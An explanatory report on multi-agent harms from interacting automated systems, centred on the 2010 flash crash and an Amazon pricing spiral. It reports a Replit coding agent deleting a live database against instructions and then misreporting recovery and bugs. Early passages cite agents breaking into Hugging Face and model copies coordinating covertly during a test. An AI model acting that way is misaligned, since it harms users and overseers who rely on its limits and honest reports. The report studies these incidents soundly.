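# Harms from interacting AI systems: which have been observed and which are still hypothetical

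## What counts as an observed multi-agent harm

A multi-agent harm is damage that several AI systems cause by acting in the same place, such as a stock market, a street or a computer network. Each system may behave acceptably when its developer tests it alone and cause harm only when it interacts with others. Researchers have warned of such harms for years, from price-fixing by software to groups of programs that nobody controls. People still disagreed in 2026 about how much of this had already happened outside the laboratory.

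In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that "empirical evidence for such failures in deployed systems remains limited". In August, Anderson (2026) appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written on behalf of the Cooperative AI Foundation: "We've now seen these threat models actually realised." Anderson based this on three incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate during a UK government test. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to copies of Anthropic's Claude.

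The two verdicts are more compatible than they seem. Two of the three incidents came to light after February, and both took place during tests of the models, not in products that customers were using. The third, the espionage campaign, had been public since November 2025, but people directed it, and Bengio and colleagues were writing about unintended failures and covered attacks elsewhere. Someone could accept every fact in Anderson's post and still think the evidence from deployed systems is limited.

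Anderson put some large qualifications in the footnotes. OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and had used models with weakened refusals for hacking requests. Many details were missing, outside investigations were still running, and Anderson calls the post's reading of the incident "somewhat speculative". The foundation is not neutral, since its staff led the work on the best-known catalogue of these dangers. When they published it in February 2025, they wrote in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* that "the majority of these dynamics have not yet emerged". The claim that such dangers had been "actually realised" came eighteen months later, after three incidents. Whether that claim is justified depends a good deal on what one counts as an observed multi-agent harm.

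### Agents, simple and otherwise

An agent is a program that acts in a market, on a website, on a street or in a computer system without a person approving each action. An LLM agent is an agent whose decisions come from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an LLM agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, the result comes back as new input, and the loop starts again. The study does not call a system without that loop an agent.

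*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025) tends to reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though it acknowledges that the border is not always clear. A script that reads a rival shop's price and sets its own a little lower would not count as an agent in that sense. It still belongs in the evidence because this report is about interaction, and the script reacts to another program that reacts to it in turn. Such programs have also handled real money for years, in markets where regulators and economists can measure the damage. Hammond and colleagues draw on them as evidence too.

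Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody knows how far findings about older kinds of agents carry over to agents built on language models. Unlike a repricing script, an LLM agent can read an argument and act on it, or try something its developer never thought of. Cases involving older agents can establish that interacting programs do harm people, but they provide very little evidence of how often LLM agents will. Claims about LLM agents therefore need cases that involve LLM agents.

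A harm counts as multi-agent if the interaction or shared behaviour of two or more agents contributed substantially to it. This definition is based on Hammond and colleagues, who leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and Reid and colleagues, who likewise treat single-agent failures as background. "Substantially" is vague, but hardly any real accident has a single cause, so a stricter definition would leave almost nothing to study.

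### Ways of failing together

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents are after and by whether anyone wanted them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. For example, a road is safe if everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right, but not if half the drivers do each, even though they all want to get home. People seldom share exactly the same goal, but AI agents can, because one owner can give them all the same one. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to fade as agents get better at communicating.

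They are less hopeful about conflict, where the goals differ. Their everyday example is an automated assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everybody has one, the restaurants are fully booked on paper and nobody can get a table. The catalogue formally defines conflict very broadly, as any outcome, among agents whose interests partly overlap, in which somebody could have done better without anybody else doing worse. That includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing. For sorting actual events, it is more useful to limit the term to agents with opposed goals damaging each other or bystanders.

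Collusion is cooperation that agents were not supposed to engage in because it works against the people or rules meant to constrain them. Two bakeries on one street that quietly stop undercutting each other are colluding against their customers. Intent can be hard to establish, since two pricing programs may each learn that high prices are profitable without ever exchanging a message. More capable agents may make both conflict and collusion worse, because these problems come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill.

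Correlated failure does not fit this scheme, and the catalogue treats it separately, as an effect of how systems are connected. In a correlated failure, many copies of one system fail at the same time because they share a weakness, just as three alarm clocks on one fuse all stop when it blows. Few companies can afford to train the leading models, so many seemingly separate agents may run on the same few models. These agents need not affect each other. If a hundred copies each spoil one file, the total damage may be no worse than a hundred separate failures. Correlated failure becomes a multi-agent harm when failing at the same time does more damage than the same failures would have done one at a time.

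How much of the catalogue rests on things that happened? Of its thirteen case studies, ten describe experiments or simulations and three describe real systems in use:

- pricing software at German petrol stations
- the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse of US share prices in which trading programs played a part
- automated weapons: the Soviet "Dead Hand", built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was out of action, together with a US missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003 and killed both people on board

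The catalogue's text and footnotes add a few more cases. Two pricing bots raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to an absurd level. Software on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands appears to have colluded over the "buy box", the offer displayed most prominently on a product page. Some bots in an online forum ended up talking among themselves and sidelining the human members, which the catalogue describes as harmless.

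None of the three case studies involves an LLM agent, and the weapons should not be on the list. Dead Hand never launched anything. The 2003 shooting of a plane with people aboard did cause terrible harm, but it involved only one automated system, whose operators had a minute to override it and trusted it instead. The case is a fair warning about handing decisions to machines, but it is not evidence about interactions between them.

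### Five questions and four grades

Sorting cases like these takes five questions.

1. Were there two or more agents? Copies of one program count if each acts by itself. The parts of a single program do not.
2. Was the setting real, or had researchers built it?
3. Who was harmed, and how much, in money, injuries, lost data or lost time?
4. Would the harm have been absent or much smaller had each agent acted alone? This is the interaction test.
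5. Who documented the event, and with what access? A regulator with trading records can see things that an economist with public prices cannot. A company reading its own agents' logs sees a great deal, and chooses what to publish.

The interaction test matters most and is the hardest to apply, because it depends on what would have happened without the interaction. Nobody can rerun a market crash with half of the programs removed, but other evidence can help. Logs may show one agent reading and using what another wrote. Economists may be able to compare towns where one seller uses a pricing program with towns where two do. Investigators sometimes find a fault that explains the whole loss without any second agent, in which case the harm does not count as multi-agent. Without such evidence, the answer is a judgement and is better described as one.

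As for the strength of the evidence, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of public reports about AI agents, draw a line worth keeping. They count a harm as realised only if a real party suffered a real consequence. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a user's data without a click on anything malicious. The product was live and the attack worked, but no customer is known to have lost anything, so Kumar and colleagues class it as a demonstration. Two further distinctions help, and they give four evidence grades:

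- Realised: a real party suffered a loss, an injury or an intrusion.
- Attempted: somebody, or some agent, tried to do the harm to a real target, and it failed or nobody has shown that it succeeded.
- Produced in an experiment: researchers brought the failure about under conditions they had set up, and nobody outside was hurt.
- Hypothesised: there is an argument or a mathematical model, and no event.

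Each grade applies to a specific claim about an event. It may be beyond doubt that investors lost money in a crash but much less certain that interacting programs caused the loss, so the two claims need separate grades. The setting doesn't determine the grade either. Kumar and colleagues note that a controlled test on a live system can still injure a third party, and that an attack in the wild may cause no harm.

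### Two disasters that needed only one agent

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of automated trading. The event had the features people expect of a multi-agent disaster, with fast programs, a crowded market and humans who could not keep up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the fault step by step.

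Knight used a program called SMARS to take in customers' orders and send smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled each one. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, but did not retest the function. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch which had once turned Power Peg on. The technician installing the code missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

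When the market opened, seven servers worked properly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, and kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error, but these were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

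Knight's loss was a real and very well documented harm, but it fails the interaction test. The best case for including it is that eight copies shared one weakness, but that doesn't quite make it a correlated failure, because the runaway trading began on a single server and more servers only meant more of the same orders. The crowded market doesn't change the answer either. Other firms' programs were almost certainly trading in the same stocks, and some traders got worse prices because of Knight while others got better ones. But in 37 of the stocks, Knight's own trades were more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%. The SEC attributed the loss to the faulty code and the missing controls, and gave no role to anyone else's software. Knight settled for a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

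The other case does involve an LLM agent, a Replit coding agent that Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out in July 2025. According to Kumar and colleagues, the agent reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it by hand, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and reports, according to NDTV.

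The evidence is weaker than for Knight. Most of it consists of posts by the customer and by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page still uses the word "reportedly". But both sides agree that the agent deleted the data, and Masad wrote that this "should never be possible". The remedies fit a fault in one agent with too much access. Fortune lists automatic separation of test databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. Kumar and colleagues rightly use the deletion as their standard example of realised harm, but it involved one agent and one customer, and no account of what went wrong mentions another agent.

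## The 2010 flash crash and later sudden market falls

A flash crash is a steep fall in the price of a financial asset that happens within minutes and then mostly reverses. The best-known one hit US markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%. It had lost about 600 of those points in five minutes, and most of that sudden drop had reversed by 3:10 p.m. Nobody has traced the crash to a fault in one firm's software, as the SEC did with Knight Capital's loss, so the crash is a much stronger candidate for a multi-agent harm than that loss.

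The flash crash is also unusually well documented. The SEC investigated it with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets. Their staff issued preliminary findings on 18 May and final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the September report at length and then tests part of it against records of every trade in the futures contract where the fall began.

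### From 2:32 to 3:08 in the afternoon

That contract was the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Traders buy it to bet that share prices will rise, and sell it to bet that they will fall or to offset possible losses on shares they own. In May 2010 one E-mini was worth roughly $55,000.

Share prices had been sliding all day on worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. People decided to sell, but they left the selling to a program. It was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale ought to take.

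At first there were enough buyers. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and seldom hold anything for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. When the E-mini became slightly cheap, the arbitrageurs bought it and sold an equivalent amount of shares or of SPY, a fund that holds shares in the S&P 500 companies and itself trades like a share. This spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

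The high-frequency traders did not want to keep the contracts they had bought, and soon began selling too. Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44 the E-mini fell about 3%, and SPY fell with it. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts to one another, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading in the E-mini, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

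By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, Duffy (2010) described to Congress the last second before that. He ran CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades. The price was just under 1,070 when several sellers pushed it down to 1,062. That triggered a stop order (a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level) for 150 contracts. Selling them moved the price to 1,058.25, which triggered another stop order for 150, and the price went to 1,056. In about half a second, sales of 1,100 contracts had cut the price by more than 1%.

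The exchange had a safeguard that stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds if stop orders were about to move the E-mini more than six points. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause. When the pause ended at 2:45:33, trading resumed at almost the same price, and the E-mini gained 40 points within three minutes.

Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling. Many trading firms' automatic systems had detected the sharp moves and stopped trading, so real offers to buy became scarce. In some shares, only stub quotes remained, which nobody expected to lead to trades. A market maker, a trader who stands ready both to buy and to sell, might have a duty to keep an offer open at all times. As The Trade explains, it could nominally meet that duty with a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at a penny or to sell at $100,000. On 6 May automatic orders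 traded against these quotes, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for a cent.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from ordinary investors. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop, and most shares had also recovered. The stock exchanges later cancelled the trades that were 60% or more off, but the futures exchange cancelled none of its trades.

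### How trading among other programs can speed up a seller

The 9% rule limits the seller to a small share of the trading, but this protects the price less than it seems to, because trading volume does not measure how many people want to buy. If two programs sell the same contract back and forth ten times, volume goes up by ten without any new buyers.

Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute. The program starts by selling 900. If the buyers keep those contracts, the volume for that minute is 10,900, so the program sells 981 in the next minute and soon settles at 989. But if the buyers resell each contract five times within the minute, each one changes hands six times. The 900 contracts then add 5,400 to the volume, for a total of 15,400, and the program sells 1,386 in the next minute. If those contracts are resold at the same rate, it sells 1,648 the minute after that.

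In general, let *B* be the trading that has nothing to do with the program, *S* the program's own sales in a minute, and *h* the number of times each of its contracts changes hands. Then:

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (*B* + *h* × *S*)

The table shows contracts sold per minute when *B* is 10,000.

| Minute | Buyers keep the contracts (*h* = 1) | Five resales (*h* = 6) | Twelve resales (*h* = 13) |
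|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,953 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 3,185 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,627 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 6,313 |

With five resales, the selling levels off at about 1,957 contracts a minute, roughly twice the pace without resales. If each contract changes hands more than about 11 times (1 divided by 0.09), the selling keeps speeding up until the program has nothing left to sell. This can happen without a bug on either side, while the seller keeps to its 9% target and the other programs avoid holding unwanted contracts.

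Something like this probably did happen. The regulators found that the program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the same company had made another sale of that size, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. The two sales are not fully comparable, because the earlier one combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time. But the earlier sale does show that an order of this size did not have to be sold as quickly as it was on 6 May.

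The loop explains why the program sold so quickly, but its timing means it does not fully explain the fall in prices. The most frantic passing of contracts ended one second before the pause, so most of the extra selling it triggered would have come afterwards. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so, while prices were rising. Fast selling was evidently not enough to push the price down once buyers had returned, so the crash also depended on buyers disappearing.

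### Rival explanations

Every sale needs a buyer, so the interaction test for 6 May is whether prices would have fallen much less if the other programs had not reacted to the seller and to each other. The regulators' account implies that they would have. In that account, a person's decision to sell started the fall, and the reactions of several kinds of program turned it into a crash.

The order was the largest change that any trader had made to its E-mini position in one day that year. Some people still thought it was too ordinary to have started the crash. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls it "large but basically unremarkable" and notes that Waddell & Reed had made similar trades for decades. By Duffy's total, the 75,000 contracts were also only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, but it makes more sense to compare the order with the number of contracts that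 other traders were willing to hold.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined more than 15,000 trading accounts and identified those that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. They called the 16 most active of these the High Frequency Traders. These 16 accounts made up about a third of all trading over the three days before the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, on 6 May or before. A larger group of slower market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, longer-term investors as a group sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Despite their large share of trading, the High Frequency Traders could take on only a small part of that surplus.

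The study also tested whether the fast programs behaved differently during the crash. It compared second-by-second changes in their holdings with changes in price, both on the three ordinary days and during the fall. The relationship hardly changed for the fast programs, but it did change for the slower market makers.

Interacting programs can cause harm even when none of them behaves unusually, so this does not clear the high-frequency traders or count against a multi-agent harm. Kirilenko and colleagues found that on ordinary days the fast traders made about 34% of the sales that accepted a standing offer to buy, but 55% of such sales just before the price dropped a step. They tended to take the last offers at the better price, leaving slower traders to deal at the worse one. This costs the slower traders a little when there are plenty of buyers, but probably makes the price fall faster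 when there are almost none. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell significantly further as they sold.

The study draws no causal conclusion from the link between holdings and prices, since each affects the other. Its data contain only completed trades, so they don't show when a program withdrew an offer before anybody accepted it. The study is also not an independent check on the regulators, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the September 2010 report drew on an early version of their analysis.

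Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, instead blame the way US trading is split among many separate markets. They argue that arbitrageurs connected the E-mini to the much larger pool of people willing to buy shares. While the arbitrageurs were active, a buyer of SPY indirectly helped absorb Waddell & Reed's contracts. When they stopped, the seller had to rely on the remaining buyers in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for this "suggestive". If they are right, much of the harm came from programs that stopped interacting. It would still be a multi-agent harm, because the seller's program kept selling at a pace that made sense only while the arbitrageurs were active.

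The split may also have determined which securities fared worst. Kirilenko and colleagues cite research on exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. The funds that fell all the way to stub quotes tended to be those whose trading was most scattered. Slow information could have made this worse. Some trade reports arrived as much as 90 seconds late, according to a study by the economist Eric Aldrich and co-authors that UC Santa Cruz (2016) described. It makes sense for a program to stop trading when its prices are that old, and a program that does not detect the delay will trade at the wrong price.

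The last explanation is that a trader manipulated the market. In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the US government charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. Sarao used a modified trading program to keep large sell orders just far enough from the market price to avoid being filled, so that others would expect a fall. On 6 May his fake orders came to about $200 million, and his program changed or replaced them some 19,000 times. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, put his total alleged profits from spoofing at $40 million. His alleged profit on the day of the crash was $850,000. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

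Sarao's plea established that he had spoofed the market, but not that he had caused the crash. The CFTC held him significantly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders that day, although its September 2010 report had not mentioned him. Aldrich accepted the spoofing allegations but thought the crash could have happened without Sarao. The timing supports Aldrich's view, since according to the government's complaint, Sarao switched his program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. His orders may well have made an already unstable market worse in the hours before, but even then the harm would have depended on other traders' programs reacting to his fake orders.

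Most of these explanations can be true together, and all of them leave some role for interaction. The best argument against calling the crash a multi-agent harm is that it might have happened without computers. In some economic models, a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms market makers' willingness to take risks and the price collapses, whether or not software is involved. But human traders could hardly have passed 27,000 contracts around in 14 seconds, and a human broker would probably have hesitated before selling Accenture shares for a cent each. The view that interaction contributed substantially to the speed and depth of the crash is therefore a judgement, though a well-supported one, and nobody has been able to calculate how much smaller the fall would have been without it.

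### Who lost money

The trillion-dollar figure that newspapers often give for the flash crash is the drop in the market value of all shares at the low point, and most of that value returned within half an hour. An investor who did nothing between 2:30 and 3:10 lost very little. The real losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, and in most cases their buyers gained the same amount.

Many of the sellers were ordinary investors with stop orders, meant to limit their losses. An investor with a stop order at $36 on a $40 share might reasonably have expected to get about $36, but on 6 May the order could be filled at whatever price was on offer once the share fell to $36. The exchanges cancelled trades that were more than 60% off, so a sale at $10 was cancelled, while a sale at $18 stood and the investor lost more than half the value of the share. Cancellations could also hurt traders who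 had bought at the bottom and resold a few minutes later, because they might lose the purchase and still have to honour the sale.

Such cases were a small part of the day's trading. The regulators found that over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands at prices within 10% of their 2:40 level. Waddell & Reed sold a large part of its contracts at depressed prices, and Menkveld and Yueshen conclude that an event like this can be extremely costly for the large seller. The crash therefore did actual harm to many victims, who mostly lost modest sums and probably included Waddell & Reed, whose program started the fall.

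### A false tweet, a quiet night and a wave of forced sales

Three later sudden falls each started differently. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices dropped about 1% within a couple of minutes, briefly taking about $136 billion off the value of the S&P 500 companies. Prices recovered almost as quickly once it was clear the report was false.

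Trading firms were already using programs that scan the news for words such as "explosion", and observers widely blamed these programs for the fall. If many of them sold because they reacted to the same tweet, this was a correlated failure, and selling at the same moment would have done more damage than the same sales spread over an hour. But people read the tweet too, and some of them sold. The fall is well established, but no public reconstruction separates the trades made by programs from those made by people, as the trader-level one for 2010 could, so the part that interacting programs played is a guess.

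The evidence is better for the fall of the British pound on 7 October 2016. Just after midnight in London, it fell from $1.26 to as low as $1.15, then recovered to $1.24, The Independent reported. A committee of central bankers investigated and found no single cause, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017). Few traders were active at that hour. Some firms had to sell pounds to protect themselves on options, contracts that give a right to buy or sell at a set price, and the falling price then set off stop orders. The committee also thought that the staff on duty knew less about which trading programs suited such conditions, and that this appeared to have made the fall worse. Both human and automated traders pulled back when the price began to jump, according to Salmon (2017) in *Market Functioning*, a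 Bank of England speech.

*Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) measured how far dealers pulled back. It used confidential records of currency contracts that firms had agreed directly with one another rather than on an exchange. During 21 minutes of turmoil, the dealers who normally keep this market going did less than 1% of their usual trading, and the cost of buying and then selling again rose to about 60 times its normal level. Trades between dealers, which they normally use to pass on risk, fell from 61% of all transactions to 2%. The study also found a feedback loop between these contracts and ordinary currency trading. When dealers in one market could no longer rely on prices in the other, they charged more or stopped trading, which made their own prices less reliable for dealers in the other market.

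The study is good evidence that interaction between traders made the fall worse, but much weaker evidence about interaction between programs, because it groups traders by type of firm and cannot show which decisions came from software. Investors whose stop orders were triggered during the fall sold at much lower prices. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said that no institution important to the financial system had suffered material losses.

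The largest of the later events took place in cryptocurrency. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and the price of bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000. Many traders had bet with borrowed money. Somebody who puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange's software automatically sells the bitcoin shortly before that point, which is called liquidation. Each forced sale pushes the price down a little, which can trigger the next liquidation.

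The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations within a day, affecting over 1.6 million traders. That figure is the total size of the bets, including borrowed money, and the traders' own losses were much smaller. The exchange Binance later paid customers about $283 million in compensation after several tokens they had used as collateral fell far below their normal value on its platform.

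A wave of liquidations on a single exchange can involve only one agent, because one program closes everybody's positions and its sales lower the price, which triggers more liquidations. But several exchanges were liquidating at once, and a forced sale on one lowers the price on the others. Trading programs that would normally have bought also appear to have pulled back. Interaction between the exchanges' programs very likely made the losses larger, but the size of the effect is unknown because no regulator has published a reconstruction of that day like the one for 2010.

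### Trading pauses

A brief trading pause is the obvious remedy for such falls, and the five-second pause on 6 May 2010 is the best evidence for it. During a pause, falling prices cannot trigger stop orders, and programs that follow trading volume have less to follow. Traders also have time to check their data and decide whether the new price is a bargain. After the 2010 pause, the E-mini rose, while many individual shares, which had no pause, kept falling for minutes.

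Duffy told Congress that the pause had helped the recovery and that other markets should adopt one, though Duffy was defending the company's own exchange. Duffy also testified that several firms had started buying again at around 1,056, but did not make clear whether this was before or during the pause, so some recovery might have come anyway. Still, prices had been falling for 13 minutes and stopped falling at the exact second trading stopped, which is fairly persuasive evidence that the pause helped.

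The stock market already had a rule for halting all trading in 2010, but it was designed for slower falls. It set limits at falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow, and the crash came too late in the day for the 10% limit to apply, so trading would have stopped only after a 20% fall. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares. Since 2013, US exchanges have also blocked trades too far from a share's recent average price, and they pause trading in the share for five minutes if its price stays at the limit. Trading across the whole market now first halts after a 7% fall. The SEC also approved a ban on stub quotes.

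Pausing trading in one place can cause trouble in another. Duffy complained that on 6 May the New York Stock Exchange had slowed its own trading in some shares, which sent orders to smaller markets with even fewer buyers. On 24 August 2015, prices fell steeply at the opening, and the new rules triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. The price of a fund depends on the prices of the shares it holds, so while some of those shares were not trading, arbitrageurs could not tell what the fund was worth. Many chose not to trade, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

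Trading pauses also require someone with the power to halt the whole market. Currency dealers trade directly with each other, and cryptocurrency trades around the clock on exchanges in many countries, so no single authority can halt either market. The central bankers' report on the pound's fall warned that flash events were occurring in a wider range of fast electronic markets than before.

### Whether machine learning has caused a crash

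As of late 2026, no regulator was known to have attributed a market crash to agents that use machine learning, including LLM agents. The programs involved in the 2010 flash crash, the best-documented case, were far simpler. Waddell & Reed's selling program followed one fixed rule, and a stop order is a single instruction to trade once the price reaches a set level.

The lack of a finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because regulators mostly look at who traded, when and at what price. In 2006 the CME began requiring automated systems that traded its share-index contracts to register. It later extended the rule to all its products, and by May 2010 more than 10,000 systems had registered. But a trading record looks the same whether the order came from a fixed rule or a trained model. Kirilenko and colleagues identified high-frequency traders only by how much they traded and how little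 they held, so a model that had learned to trade that way would have been in the same group.

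## How two pricing programs took a book to $23.7 million

The 2010 flash crash involved so many trading programs that nobody can calculate how much each one contributed. In a much smaller case from April 2011, just two programs set the prices of a textbook on Amazon, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out what happened.

The book was *The Making of a Fly* by Peter Lawrence, a classic of developmental biology that was published in 1992 and had gone out of print. A researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to buy the lab an extra copy. As Eisen (2011) recounted in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other new copy was listed at $2,198,177.95, according to a Wired report in the AI Incident Database.

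Eisen first suspected a joke, but the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were established businesses with thousands of recent customer ratings. When Eisen reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million and were less than $5,000 apart. By the end of that day, the more expensive copy cost $3,536,675.57. Eisen kept checking until the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

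### One round a day

Eisen could not see either program, but he inferred both rules from the prices. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Suppose bordeebook starts at $100. Then profnath moves to $99.83, and bordeebook moves to 1.270589 times that, or $126.84. The next day profnath undercuts $126.84, and so on. Each full round multiplies both prices by the same number:

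0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

After *n* rounds, bordeebook's price is therefore $100 × 1.2684ⁿ, which doubles about every three rounds. It reaches $23.4 million after 52 rounds and passes the recorded peak of $23.7 million in the 53rd. Nobody recorded where the real climb began. If it began near $100 and ran at one round a day, it started in late February, and about 42 of the 52 rounds had passed before anyone in Eisen's lab looked at the page.

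The table shows prices from the last ten rounds, in millions of dollars. An asterisk marks an exact price that Eisen or Wired reported, and the rest come from applying the two factors.

| Rounds since the first sighting | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73* | 2.20* |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 3.54* |
| 4 | 4.48 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 7.21 | 9.16 |
| 8 | 11.59 | 14.73 |
| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70* |

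Starting from the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw on the second day, eight more rounds of repricing give a price within $50 of the peak. Another explanation is unlikely to fit this closely, so the mechanism is in little doubt even though no outsider has seen the code.

Other multipliers could also have made the prices climb. If one seller sets its price at *a* times the rival's and the other at *b* times, each round multiplies both prices by *a* × *b*. Prices grow without limit if that product is more than one, shrink towards zero if it is less than one, and stay the same if it is exactly one. Undercutting therefore keeps prices down only if the undercut is large enough to cancel the other seller's mark-up. Profnath undercut by only 0.17%, so any mark-up above about 0.17% would have started a climb, though a small mark-up would have made it much slower.

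Booksellers were using both kinds of rule at the time. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) describes two shortcuts novices take when they see another copy listed at $50. They ask $49 to look like the best bargain, or $55 to imply that their copy is better. These prices are 0.98 and 1.10 times the other seller's. If two programs applied those rules to each other, each round would multiply the book's price by 1.078, doubling it about every nine rounds.

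Eisen thought it impossible that the lab had found the only such spiral, and expected stranger patterns with three or more sellers. A third seller could also have stopped this spiral. If profnath's program followed the cheapest new copy, a third new copy at a fixed $150 would have kept profnath's price just below $150 and bordeebook's at about $190. The used copies evidently didn't stop the spiral, presumably because both programs ignored them.

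The interaction test is unusually easy to apply here. If the other seller's copy had stayed at $100, bordeebook's program would have priced its own at $127.06 and left it there, and profnath's would have priced its own at $99.83. Neither rule could produce a price in the millions without the other, and neither program had a bug like Knight Capital's, because each did what its owner had presumably asked for.

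### Why would a seller charge more than a rival?

Profnath had an obvious reason to be slightly cheaper, but bordeebook's rule looks self-defeating, because any buyer could see a cheaper new copy on the same page. Eisen first considered reputation as an explanation. Bordeebook had far more positive feedback than most sellers, and some buyers might pay extra for the reassurance, but he doubted that enough of them would.

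Eisen's preferred explanation was that bordeebook did not have the book but had listed it after seeing another seller's copy, which it planned to buy if an order came in. It would have to charge enough to cover that purchase and make a profit, which would explain a mark-up of 27%.

This is a guess about bordeebook, but other Amazon sellers seem to have done the same thing. Carlos Bueno's children's book, *Lauren Ipsum*, sold for $14.95 and was printed only when somebody ordered it. In *How Bots Seized Control of My Pricing Strategy*, Bueno describes finding an automated seller offering a copy for $55.63. Because there was no stock of new copies for the seller to hold, Bueno concluded that it would order one from Amazon if anybody paid its price. This is also an inference, but a stronger one than Eisen's.

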